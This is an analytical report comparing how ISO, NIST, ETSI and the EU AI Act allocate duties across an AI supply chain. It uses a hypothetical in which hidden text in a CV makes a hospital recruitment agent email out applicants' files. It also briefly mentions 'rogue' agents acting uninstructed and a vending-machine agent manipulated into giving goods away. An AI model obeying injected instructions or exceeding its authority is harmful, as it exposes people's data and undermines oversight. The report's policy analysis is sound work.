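ISO/IEC 22989 only defines terms, so it assigns no duties to the roles it names. The hospital is an AI customer, but the standard does not specify whether an AI customer has to test the agent.

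### How ISO/IEC 42001 works

Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI, such as a company that writes AI recruitment software, can adopt the management-system standard ISO/IEC 42001 (2023).

1. The company determines its own roles and decides which activities the management system will cover. It has to consider what customers and other interested parties require, but it draws the boundary itself. It might include the recruitment software and leave out a reporting tool that it also sells.
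2. It assesses the risks, using criteria that it has set. It also assesses how its systems could affect individuals and society, and takes the results into account.
3. It chooses measures, called controls, to deal with the risks. It then compares them with the 38 controls in the standard's Annex A to check that it hasn't overlooked a necessary one.
4. It writes a *statement of applicability*, which lists the controls it needs and justifies any from Annex A that it leaves out.
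5. Its managers approve the plan and accept whatever risk remains. The company then carries out the plan, audits itself and corrects what goes wrong.

Every step is a binding requirement, but the company decides most of what each step contains. Two builders with nearly identical products could reach different conclusions about prompt injection and both conform, if each can show its reasoning. The managers who accept the remaining risk may also be accepting it for other people, such as the applicants.

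Section A.10 of the annex deals with suppliers and customers. It contains three controls.

Control A.10.2 requires the organisation to ensure that responsibilities over the life of the AI system are allocated between itself, its partners, suppliers, customers and other third parties. It does not specify who should get which responsibility. For example, a builder could itself ensure that a person approves outgoing attachments, or it could give that job to its customers, and either choice would satisfy the control. A builder would not satisfy it if it had never considered the matter.

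Under control A.10.3 of ISO/IEC 42001, which covers suppliers, the organisation needs a process to ensure that its use of suppliers' products and services fits its own approach to responsible AI. The builder therefore has to examine the model and the connector in some way, but it decides what to look for. The control binds only the buyer, so a model maker doesn't acquire any duties because a customer has adopted the standard.

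**A.10.4 (customers)** requires the organisation to ensure that its approach takes account of its customers' expectations and needs. This is the weakest of the three, since a company can consider an expectation and then decide not to meet it. It also covers only customers, and the applicants are not the builder's customers.

A company may omit any of these controls if it can justify the omission, though a builder that buys a model from one company and sells software to another would struggle to justify omitting A.10.2.

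A bigger difficulty is that each organisation keeps its own records. The builder might record the approval of attachments as the task of "the customer", while the hospital records it as the task of "the software supplier". Both organisations could pass an audit despite this mutually assumed duty if each auditor saw only one set of records. A careful auditor would ask for a contract or other evidence that the other company had agreed. The word "allocated" in A.10.2 supports this request, because a responsibility has hardly been allocated to a company that has never heard of it.

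### What a certificate covers

An organisation that wants to prove it meets ISO/IEC 42001 can hire a certification body to audit it. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, requires a two-stage first audit, a further visit at least once a year and a full renewal every three years. Auditors examine only a sample of the organisation's work.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate applies only to the management system within its stated scope. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a company may not put the certification mark on a product in a way that suggests the product conforms. A hospital that sees "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" on a supplier's website should read the scope and ask for the statement of applicability to see which controls the supplier left out.

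ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) requires bodies that audit and certify AI management systems to use auditors who understand AI and its particular risks, and to allow enough time for the audit. Auditors need this knowledge because ISO/IEC 42001 relies heavily on the company's own risk assessment, and an auditor who had never heard of prompt injection might accept an assessment that left it out. However, even a well-qualified auditor does not have to test the agent itself.

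AI systems also change between audits. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies of accountability for language-model applications, points out that model makers update models and safety layers after release, while deployers change the data and instructions around them. The system an inspector examines may not be the one running a week later. This is a reason not to rely on certifying management, but it is also a reason to do it, because a one-off product test would go out of date just as fast, whereas an auditor can at least check that the builder tests each update before sending it to customers.

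### NIST's framework and its "actor tasks"

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is voluntary, and NIST issues no certificates for it. The framework groups the work into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. For each, it lists desired outcomes, many of them worded without naming who is responsible, such as "Policies and procedures are in place".

NIST divides the work by task more than by company. In NIST's *Appendix A*, "AI Development" tasks include building, training and testing models. "AI Deployment" covers decisions about how a system fits its setting, along with related work such as piloting it, checking that it works with older software and ensuring that it complies with the law. Other tasks include design, procurement, testing, management oversight, and operation and monitoring. NIST lists system integrators and software developers under deployment, so the term covers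 application builders as well as deployers.

A company may do several of these tasks, or share one with other companies. The hospital can use NIST's list to check that somebody is doing each task, but the list does not show which of the five organisations should do it.

Several of the framework's outcomes deal with suppliers, which NIST calls third-party entities. For example, GOVERN 6.1 calls for policies on the risks they bring, GOVERN 6.2 for contingency plans in case high-risk data or AI systems from a supplier fail, and MAP 4.1 for a way to identify the technical and legal risks of a system's components. These tasks fall to the buyer, as they do under ISO's control on suppliers. NIST warns that a supplier's technology may be opaque and that the supplier may tolerate more or less risk than the buyer, which makes the tasks harder.

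### Counting the actions in the generative AI profile

A profile adapts parts of a general framework to one technology, sector or risk. In its 2024 profile for generative AI, NIST took some of the framework's outcomes and added specific actions under each. The profile shows how narrowing a framework affects the division of work.

Under GOVERN 6.2, for example, the profile suggests that an organisation define who is responsible for each part of incident response, rehearse the plan, and check contracts for terms that shift liability unexpectedly. It also suggests asking suppliers to notify the organisation of serious incidents. All of these steps would have helped the hospital. But the supplier can refuse this request, and a single hospital group may have little bargaining power against a large model maker.

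The profile lists more than 200 actions in tables, and below each table NIST names the tasks it concerns. The first 159 actions cover governing and mapping risks and most of measuring them. They divide as follows:

| Tasks named below the table | Actions |
|---|---|
| AI Deployment but not AI Development | 56 |
| AI Development but not AI Deployment | 24 |
| Both | 17 |
| Neither | 62 |

The deployment tables contain 73 actions in total, and the development tables contain 41. Most of the 62 actions in the last row come from tables for management, procurement or testing.

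The profile therefore leans towards deployment, but the figures are a rough guide. NIST attached the tasks to whole tables, not to individual actions, and warned that not every task applies to every action in a table. Tables labelled for deployment and not for development include checking that the training data contain no duplicates, documenting a model's training algorithms and testing whether it resists prompt injection. If the hospital took the labels literally, it would have several misplaced duties, such as checking training data it can't access. NIST probably didn't intend this, since it leaves organisations to judge which actions apply to them, but a small deployer would need some expertise to make that judgement.

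### NIST's work since 2024

NIST has since moved towards security and agents. Its Cyber AI Profile, released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, adapts the agency's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It covers protecting AI systems, using AI to defend computer networks and resisting attacks that use AI.

The slides for a workshop on the profile by NIST (2026) also list a project called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems. The overlays adapt SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, to particular uses of AI. NIST proposed five in August 2025. Four are for organisations that use AI, and respectively cover generative AI, predictive AI, single agents and groups of agents. The fifth is for developers. An organisation could pick the overlay that matches what it does, which is easier than working out which of 200 actions apply.

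The overlays could also have more force than the AI framework. US federal agencies have to use SP 800-53, so an agency that adopted an overlay might write parts of it into supplier contracts, though a private hospital could still ignore the overlay.

NIST's work on agents is less specific about who should do what. In January 2026 its AI centre, CAISI, asked companies and researchers how to secure agents against threats such as hijacking. ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026) explains that the answers would inform voluntary guidelines. The following month, NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* set out plans to help industry lead the development of agent standards, support open-source protocols, and advance research on agents' security and identity. An industry-led process brings in people who understand the products,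 but it also gives companies a large say in whether a standard includes duties that would most likely fall on them.

In August 2026 NIST staff began a series of blog posts on how agents identify themselves and obtain permission to act. The second, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), appeared in October. Better identity systems would help an investigator connect the hospital's agent with the email it sent, but the posts do not require anyone to build them.

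### The October 2026 practices for "rogue" agents

*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026), an opinion piece published by TechRadar on 3 December 2026, argues that NIST's safety "playbook" leaves victims dangerously exposed. The playbook is almost certainly *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a joint document by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA). *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes it in similar words. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the US government has adopted "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the term in the document's title does not refer to a new kind of system.

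The document contains ten voluntary practices to prepare for, detect, stop, recover from and report incidents in which an agent exceeds its instructions. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents with little supervision, and "may also apply" to deployers.

Parnes's criticism is partly fair. The agencies did consider outsiders. Under the ten practices, organisations should coordinate with affected parties and open a channel for third parties to report incidents. But the practices are voluntary, so a victim cannot insist on either.

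The document also would not class the leak of the applicants' files in the hospital case as a "control incident", even though nobody at the hospital wanted it. The document covers incidents in which an agent takes significant *uninstructed* actions, meaning that neither its operator nor an attacker directed them. According to a footnote, an action caused by prompt injection counts as instructed.

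This definition is sensible because an agent that breaks its limits unprompted needs a different investigation from one that an outsider has tricked. The leak would still be a cybersecurity incident under NIST's older definition, which includes a threat to the confidentiality of information, so NIST's ordinary incident guidance would apply. But a hospital that looked for guidance under "agents that do not act as authorised" could easily conclude that none applied to its case.

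Several of the preparations would have helped anyway. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend giving an agent access only to what it needs, restricting its network connections to a list of approved destinations where possible, and sending any necessary traffic through a monitored gateway. A similar list of approved email recipients would have stopped the leak.

### ETSI's named roles

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) is a European standard, which national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt. This status does not make it law or give it the legal effect of a harmonised standard under the EU AI Act.

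The document assigns duties to three roles. *Developers* create or adapt an AI model or system. *System Operators* deploy one within their infrastructure or maintain it. *Data Custodians* control permissions for the data and look after its integrity. The document also names End-users and Affected Entities, mainly as groups for the other three to inform or protect.

The standard has 13 principles, divided into 72 provisions:

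| Who has the duty | Provisions |
|---|---|
| Developers alone | 19 |
| System Operators alone | 12 |
| Data Custodians alone | 1 |
| Developers and System Operators, with a separate task for each | 4 |
| Two or more roles together | 27 |
| No responsible role named | 9 |

Of the 72 provisions, 36 assign a task to one role or give each role its own task. Nine name no role. Most of these nine concern staff training and similar matters, and address "organizations" in general.

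One provision requires System Operators to test a system before deploying it, with support from Developers. In the hospital case, the hospital must therefore test the products together, which the first section gave as an example of an unassigned duty.

The other provision requires Developers to tell System Operators about security threats that the Developers cannot resolve, and requires System Operators to inform End-users. Prompt injection is one such threat. If the builder knew about it and did not warn the hospital, the hospital could point to the provision that the builder had broken. If the builder sent the warning but the hospital never told its recruiters, the hospital would be in breach. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the hospital would first have to find out how each company had allocated the task.

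ETSI's choice of verbs is less favourable to deployers. Nine of the 12 provisions for System Operators alone are requirements ("shall") rather than recommendations ("should"), compared with only ten of the 19 for Developers alone. For example, the hospital must test the system before deployment ("shall"), but Developers are only advised to share the findings of their own tests ("should"). A Developer could therefore conform without passing on results that would show the hospital where to look for problems, although it must give the hospital some support. The numbers are small, and a provision's importance does not depend only on its verb, but overall the firmer duties fall on the party with less information.

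### Where ETSI's roles are too broad

AI News, a trade publication, argues that the standard settles who is responsible for the risk by defining these roles. ETSI promotes the standard as giving developers, regulators and businesses clarity and consistency. Both claims are more convincing for a product with one supplier than for one with four.

| Party in the hospital case | ISO/IEC 22989 | NIST's framework | ETSI |
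|---|---|---|---|
| Company that trained the model | AI producer and provider | AI Development | Developer |
| Company that runs the model | AI provider | Third-party entity | Perhaps a System Operator |
| Company that wrote the software | AI producer, provider and customer | AI Design and AI Deployment | Developer, perhaps also a System Operator |
| Company that makes the connector | Perhaps an AI partner | Third-party entity | No clear role |
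| Hospital group | AI customer | AI Deployment, Operation and Monitoring, Procurement | System Operator |
| Job applicants | AI subjects | Affected individuals | Affected Entities, if the definition is read generously |

ETSI's definition of Developers covers both the model maker, which created the model, and the application builder, which created a system around it. A provision that begins "Developers shall" therefore applies to both without dividing the task between them, and theirs is the work that is hardest to tell apart from outside. It is reasonable that each has to test what it releases. But when the hospital asks for support with its own test, either company could refer the hospital to the other.

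The connector company has no obvious place because it makes an ordinary program that sends email, and neither creates nor deploys an AI system. The ETSI standard covers it indirectly. Developers and System Operators must assess the risks of any external component they use, and should ensure that any external provider they work with follows the standard.

Some shared provisions cause more trouble than others. Developers and System Operators shall both ensure that an AI system gets only the permissions it needs on other systems. This works well because the developer can limit what the software requests, the hospital operating it can limit what it grants, and either limit may be enough. The provision on human oversight works less well. Where an organisation relies on oversight to control a risk, "Developers and/or System Operators" shall design and maintain the technical measures for it. If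 an update switches off an approval step, the developer and the hospital could each read "and/or" as making the other responsible.

ETSI also offers little to the applicants. It recommends, but does not require, that Developers and System Operators support End-users and Affected Entities during and after an incident. It suggests agreeing the process in contracts with End-users, not with the people affected. Its definition of Affected Entities describes them as "not directly affected" by AI systems. Read literally, this would leave out an applicant whose files the agent had sent to a stranger. The wording looks like a drafting slip, since NIST's very similar definition includes people whom a system affects directly or indirectly.

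### Flexibility or a traceable duty

One argument for the ISO and NIST approach is that AI businesses vary. Cen and colleagues found many companies with more than one role in the supply chain, and a fixed list of duties would often fit them badly. AI News gives the example of a financial firm that adapts an open-source model to detect fraud, which makes it both a Developer and a System Operator under ETSI's standard. Such a firm can easily decide which of its departments should do what. A flexible standard also lasts longer, because companies can reassign the work when the technology changes. Finally, a committee that assigns a task to a specific party may choose the wrong one, as in the first wording of the invented connector rule.

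The case for ETSI's approach is that outsiders can trace a duty to a role. A buyer can copy the provision into a contract, an assessor knows whose records to ask for, and two suppliers' answers are easier to compare. ETSI also has a companion document on assessing conformity, so outsiders can ask a company that claims to conform to show how it met each provision. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a buyer would have to read each supplier's own allocation of duties, with no assurance that the allocations fit together.

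The disagreement is largely about whether companies would allocate duties well if left to themselves. One reason for doubt is that organisations routinely deploy language models without naming anyone accountable for them, according to Chaturvedi and colleagues. They also found that the literature calls for human oversight without specifying who should review the output, on what evidence and with what power to overrule it. Their review did not measure how often certified companies have these problems, and a company that has gone through an ISO/IEC 42001 audit has at least had to consider them. Another reason for doubt is unequal bargaining power, since a large model maker can offer the same terms to thousands of customers and a small deployer will usually accept the duties it is given.

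Assigning a task to the right party does not ensure that the party does it, as the patchy use of BCP 38's address filter shows. Like BCP 38, ETSI's provisions are voluntary unless a contract or law makes them binding.

A buyer can combine the two approaches, because ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation add controls from other sources to those in Annex A. The hospital could require the builder to include ETSI's provisions in its statement of applicability, and the contract could name one company for each provision that ETSI assigns to several. One company would then be responsible for the approval step before anyone switched it off. The hospital would still have to notice that ETSI's "and/or" leaves open which company is responsible, and the builder would have to agree to the terms.

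## How the EU AI Act and its harmonised standards divide duties

The EU AI Act is binding law, whereas companies can choose whether to adopt an ISO or ETSI standard. The Act gives separate duties to the provider of a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many kinds of task), the provider of an AI system and the deployer. It classes recruitment as a high-risk use, for which most duties fall on the system's provider. The provider is usually the application builder, but a customer can become the provider by putting its own name on the system or changing its purpose.

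### The dates in force

Lawmakers passed the Act in 2024 and amended it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), by the European Parliament and Council. This regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

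| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Duties of model providers | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Most other rules, including those on labelling AI content | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems for listed uses | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Employment is one of the listed uses, as the law firm Cuatrecasas notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. In December 2026, the Commission's AI Office can therefore already enforce duties against the company that trained the hospital's model, while the application builder and the hospital have another year before their duties begin.

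If the builder lawfully sells one unit of its software before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model after that date without meeting the new requirements, until it significantly changes the design. AI products change often, so few are likely to stay exempt for many years, but the builder will be the first to judge whether a new model under the same interface is a significant change.

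### What each role has to do

Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose model must:

- document the model, including its training and testing, for the AI Office and national authorities;
- give companies that want to build the model into their systems enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
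- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Article 54 requires model providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Providers of these models must reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the models from intruders and test them, including by attacking them. Providers of free and open-source models do not have to write the two sets of documentation or appoint a representative, unless the model has systemic risk.

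The provider of a high-risk system has a longer list. Under Article 16, it must ensure that the system meets the technical requirements in Articles 8 to 15, which cover risk management, data, documentation, logs, instructions for the deployer, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It must also:

- run a quality management system, under Article 17;
- put its name and address on the system or its documents;
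- keep the documentation and any logs it controls;
- complete a conformity assessment, sign a declaration of conformity and add the CE mark;
- register the system in an EU database;
- correct or withdraw a system that does not comply, and prove compliance to an authority that asks;
- make the system accessible to people with disabilities.

For recruitment systems, the provider does the conformity assessment itself, so no outside body has to examine the software before it goes on sale.

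Article 26 requires the deployer of a high-risk system to:

- use the system according to its instructions;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a risk, and report serious incidents;
- keep the logs it controls for at least six months;
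- tell people when the system makes or helps to make decisions about them.

Under Article 27, a hospital that is a public body or provides a public service must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before using it.

Suppose these rules had applied when the hidden text in a CV made the agent send out the other applicants' files. Article 15 would have required the application builder to take appropriate measures against inputs designed to make the model err. Article 14 would have required it to plan for human oversight, either by building a measure into the product or by identifying one for the hospital to carry out. This largely settles the question that ETSI's "and/or" leaves open. If the builder's instructions required the hospital to keep the approval step on and the hospital switched it off, the hospital would have breached Article 26. If the builder left approval out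 of the instructions, it would have to explain why it thought its other measures were enough.

The leak alone would not prove that the builder had broken the law, because Article 15 requires only an appropriate level of protection.

The model maker's duties have less bearing on this leak. The duties on systemic risk concern large-scale harms, such as help with biological weapons, so they do not cover the theft of a few files. The builder is entitled to information about the model's limits, but the minimum list in the Act's annexes covers matters such as intended tasks, input formats and training data. It does not include evaluation results, which the model maker has to put in its documentation for regulators. A builder that wants to know how often prompt injection succeeds against the model may have to negotiate for the figures.

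### How another company becomes the provider

Article 25 deals with changes of role and with suppliers. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page, which the Commission maintains, gives the amended text. Under paragraph 1, a deployer, distributor, importer or other company becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of three situations:

- It puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
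- It substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, such as a general chatbot, so that the system becomes high-risk.

A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the technical requirements or changes the intended purpose.

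The rule about names applies "without prejudice to contractual arrangements" that allocate the obligations differently. This could mean that a contract can keep the original provider in its role, or that it only settles which company does the work, while the authorities still pursue the company whose name is on the product.

Under paragraph 2, the original provider stops being the provider of that particular system but must help the new provider. The Omnibus specified that, where relevant, the original provider must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, describe known limitations and failures, and give targeted access for testing.

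The original provider has none of these duties if it has clearly specified that its system is "not to be changed into a high-risk AI system". The paragraph prescribes no form for this, so a sentence in the terms of use may be enough. The exception makes sense only for a change of purpose, because a provider cannot sensibly forbid customers to make a system high-risk if it was already high-risk when sold.

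Paragraph 3 covers safety components in regulated products. If a company sells a ventilator under its own name and the ventilator contains a high-risk AI safety component, the company is the component's provider, even if another firm wrote the software.

### The written agreement with suppliers

Under paragraph 4, the provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with anyone who supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The company that makes the mailbox connector therefore has a duty under this paragraph, although it has no clear role in ETSI's standard.

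Suppliers are exempt if they offer their tools or components to the public under a free and open-source licence. A volunteer who publishes a connector could hardly negotiate with every company that downloads it, and the builder can at least read the code. But the builder may find that nobody is obliged to answer its questions.

The exemption does not cover general-purpose models, so the maker of an open-source general-purpose model needs an agreement with the builder, even though Article 53 usually frees the maker from writing documentation for builders. The agreement may be the builder's only claim to information, but the maker may not know the builder exists.

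Paragraph 5 protects intellectual property and trade secrets when a company shares information under paragraphs 2 and 3. It does not mention the supplier agreements in paragraph 4, though the Act's preamble says suppliers should not have to compromise their trade secrets.

A supplier may also risk little by refusing to sign. The Act's main list of fines, as adopted in 2024, covers breaches of Articles 16 and 26 but not of Article 25. Member states set other penalties for "operators", which include providers, deployers, importers and similar companies. A company that only makes an email connector does not appear to be an operator. The Omnibus lets the AI Office fine breaches that are not on the list, but only by operators of the systems it supervises. But the builder can be fined if it fails to comply because a supplier would not help. Its practical remedy is to find another supplier, which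 is much easier for an email connector than for a leading AI model.

### Changing one fact in the hospital case

In the original case, the application builder sells recruitment software under its own name, so it is the provider and the hospital group is the deployer.

If the hospital group rebrands the software as its own careers assistant, it becomes the provider even though the code is unchanged, unless its contract validly leaves that role with the builder. As provider, it needs a quality management system, technical documentation and a conformity assessment for a product it did not write. The builder has to help, and it cannot use the exception for builders that forbid high-risk uses. The rule is reasonable for a software company that resells another firm's product, because buyers rely on the name they see. It is harsher on a hospital that only wanted its logo on the applicants' screen,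 and Article 25 does not specify whether a logo beside the builder's name counts.

If the hospital instead retrains the system, it could become the provider of the system, the model or both. It becomes the system's provider if the modification is substantial. Training the agent on the hospital's past hiring decisions could introduce bias or make the rankings less accurate, so it would probably count as substantial unless the builder had defined it as a permitted change and assessed it in advance. In that case, the builder would remain the provider.

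Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Its duties as provider cover only the modification. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original amount, the threshold is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> calculations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> for any other.

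The hospital would fall far below this threshold. Training a language model takes roughly six calculations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a short piece of text). If the original model has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, its training took about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, and the threshold is a third of that, 3 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Training the whole model once on 50,000 CVs of 1,000 tokens each would take 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> calculations, or one hundred-thousandth of the threshold.

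The computing threshold spares small companies from documenting models they have barely changed. But the amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor measure of danger, because a skilled user can remove an open-weight model's safeguards with relatively little further training. A hospital that did this to its recruitment system would still be covered by the rule on substantial modification. Someone who published the altered model without turning it into a high-risk system might not be covered by either rule.

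If the hospital buys no recruitment software, a recruiter might instead connect a general AI assistant to the mailbox and tell it to rank the applicants. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), concludes that using a general system in a high-risk field would probably change its intended purpose and make the deployer the provider. The hospital would then have every duty in Article 16. If the assistant's seller had ruled out high-risk uses, the seller would not have to help the hospital under Article 25(2).

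Paragraph 4 might still require a written agreement between the seller and the hospital, because the seller supplies a system used in a high-risk system and the exception applies only to paragraph 2. But the seller could reply that it never agreed to supply a recruitment tool, and the hospital has no obvious way to make it sign.

The exception is reasonable because a company that sells a writing assistant cannot prepare it for recruitment, credit scoring and every other high-risk use, and should not acquire duties because a customer ignored its terms. But it misplaces the duty, since the hospital must document and test a system whose inner workings it cannot see. The hospital can avoid this by not using the assistant to rank candidates, but only if someone there knows the rule, and a recruiter could set up the ranking in an afternoon without reading the terms. The seller could design the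 assistant to warn users who ask it to rank job applicants. This would be far more effective than a sentence in the terms, but Article 25 does not require it.

### The harmonised standards

The Act's technical requirements leave a lot to interpretation. Article 15 does not specify, for example, how many prompt injections an agent has to resist. Harmonised standards are meant to supply this detail. The Commission requests a standard, a European standards body writes it, and the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard is then presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. An authority can still show that the system falls short, but the provider does not have to justify its approach from scratch.

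In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two of the EU's three recognised standards bodies, to write standards for high-risk systems. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, is drafting them. According to European Parliament Research, it missed the first deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025.

The first standard to come out was EN 18286, which covers quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. The Commission's decision citing it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation. A week later, European Parliament Research found that the other standards were still in development.

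| Subject of the standard | Main articles | Status in late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | 17 | Published and cited |
| Risk management | 9 | In development |
| Data quality and bias | 10 | In development |
| Logs, transparency and human oversight | 12, 13 and 14 | In development |
| Accuracy and robustness | 15 | In development |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | In development |
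| Conformity assessment | 43 | In development |

ISO/IEC 42001 does not fill the gap. The AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard did not fully match the Act, according to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*.

Even the presumption of conformity for EN 18286 is slightly uncertain. Article 40 grants the presumption for the technical requirements, which the European Commission's draft request to the standards bodies lists as Articles 9 to 15, but EN 18286 covers quality management, which is in Article 17. However, the Omnibus also refers to a presumption for the Act's wider obligations, and the Commission would have had little reason to cite the standard if it gave no benefit. An authority is therefore unlikely to challenge a builder on this point.

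EN 18286 covers the builder's procedures. The cybersecurity standard, which should apply most directly to the poisoned CV, is not ready. However, software that falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and meets that law's conditions also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

### Model makers and deployers

The Commission's request for standards covers high-risk systems and their providers. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* says EN 18286 is intended mainly for organisations that place such systems on the market or put them into service. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standard for general-purpose models.

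Model makers instead have the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which experts drafted for the Commission in 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is only for models with systemic risk. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the code, but Meta refused. Unlike a harmonised standard, the code gives signatories no presumption of conformity. A company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

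The code helps application builders somewhat by adding a deadline that Article 53 lacks. When a builder asks for further information needed to integrate the model, signatories promise to answer within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances.

The GPAI Code of Practice mainly divides responsibility for risk within the model maker. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report by DG CNECT, the European Commission's digital policy department, explains that signatories must assign four jobs: overseeing systemic risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and giving assurance that this management works. They must also give the people responsible enough money, staff, information and computing power. A regulator could therefore find out which manager was responsible for a risk. But assigning these jobs does not determine whether the model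 maker or the builder should test an agent connected to a hospital mailbox.

Deployers have neither a code nor a harmonised standard of their own. The AI Office has to write a questionnaire to help them assess effects on fundamental rights, and the Commission is preparing guidance. The planned standards on transparency and human oversight should also help indirectly, because a builder that follows them should write better instructions, which deployers have to follow. But a hospital deciding whether one trained recruiter is enough to oversee 3,000 job applications has no standard it can follow to be presumed compliant.

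The Omnibus requires the Commission to request further standards that combine the AI Act with product-safety laws. These standards could include deployers' duties, because they can cover obligations in the part of the Act that contains Article 26. But they would concern products such as medical devices and would not help with recruitment.

Who writes the standards also matters. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) warn that the AI industry's part in setting standards could weaken the limits on agents. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Neither source establishes that companies have used JTC 21 to shift duties onto deployers, but more open drafting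 would make it easier to find out whether they have.

### Supply chains that do not fit the roles

Schnurr argues that real supply chains are often much more complex than the Act's roles. In one of his examples, a builder uses a general system such as Microsoft's Copilot, which uses OpenAI's model, and Microsoft may lack some of the information about the model that the builder needs. In another, a builder reaches a model through a cloud platform and has a contract only with the platform. The hospital's supplier could easily be in this position, with no direct claim on the company that trained its model.

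Duties are even harder to divide when a system uses agents. Schnurr describes a financial adviser made up of separate agents for data analysis, trading, execution and risk, each with its own model. Together, these agents can behave in ways that no test of a single model would reveal. Agents may also call outside services, such as a search engine, while they work. If the hospital's agent used a search engine to look up an applicant's former employer, the search company would unknowingly have supplied a service to a high-risk system. The builder would struggle to get a written agreement from that company, and the open-source exemption would probably not apply, because a free service is not the same as open-source software.

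Schnurr also worries that suppliers may withhold their products from high-risk uses if the duty to share information is too vague or too heavy. He wants flexible principles with worked examples, and he doesn't want high-risk duties to spread to every supplier of ordinary software. CERRE's members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among those who supported or commented on the series that includes his paper, though he alone is responsible for its content. Companies that supply parts would benefit from a narrow duty, and he gives no figures to support his prediction about withheld products. The search engine example is stronger because it follows from the text of the law.

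Gardhouse and colleagues argue more broadly that the Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries when a company deploys it, that its risks stay fairly stable and that each party has a distinct role. Agents make all three assumptions less reliable. They also widen the gap between what model makers, builders and deployers know, so rules that depend on the provider disclosing information do not solve the problem of divided responsibility.

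Their opening example suggests why disclosure has limits. Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending machine, and an improved version performed much better in the company's offices. At the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. The newspaper could not have learned from a full report on the Anthropic trial what its own staff would persuade the agent to do. For the same reason, the hospital's agent needs a test in its own setting. Running a vending machine is also not a high-risk use, so Article 25 would not require a supplier agreement for it.

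Enforcement is divided in a similar way. The AI Office supervises the providers of general-purpose models. The Omnibus also made it responsible for supervising most systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the model maker, and national authorities supervise most of the rest. In the hospital case, the AI Office would examine the model maker, while a national authority would examine the builder and the hospital. The national authority could ask for cooperation, but the investigation of a leak caused by how the products fit together would still be split between the two.

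The Commission is responding to the uncertainty about roles by writing guidelines. *EU Commission splits AI Act's guidelines on high-risk systems* (Bertuzzi, September 2025) reported that the AI Office planned separate guidance on which systems are high-risk and on what each party in the supply chain must do. The Commission published draft guidance on which systems are high-risk on 19 May 2026, after missing a February deadline (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*).

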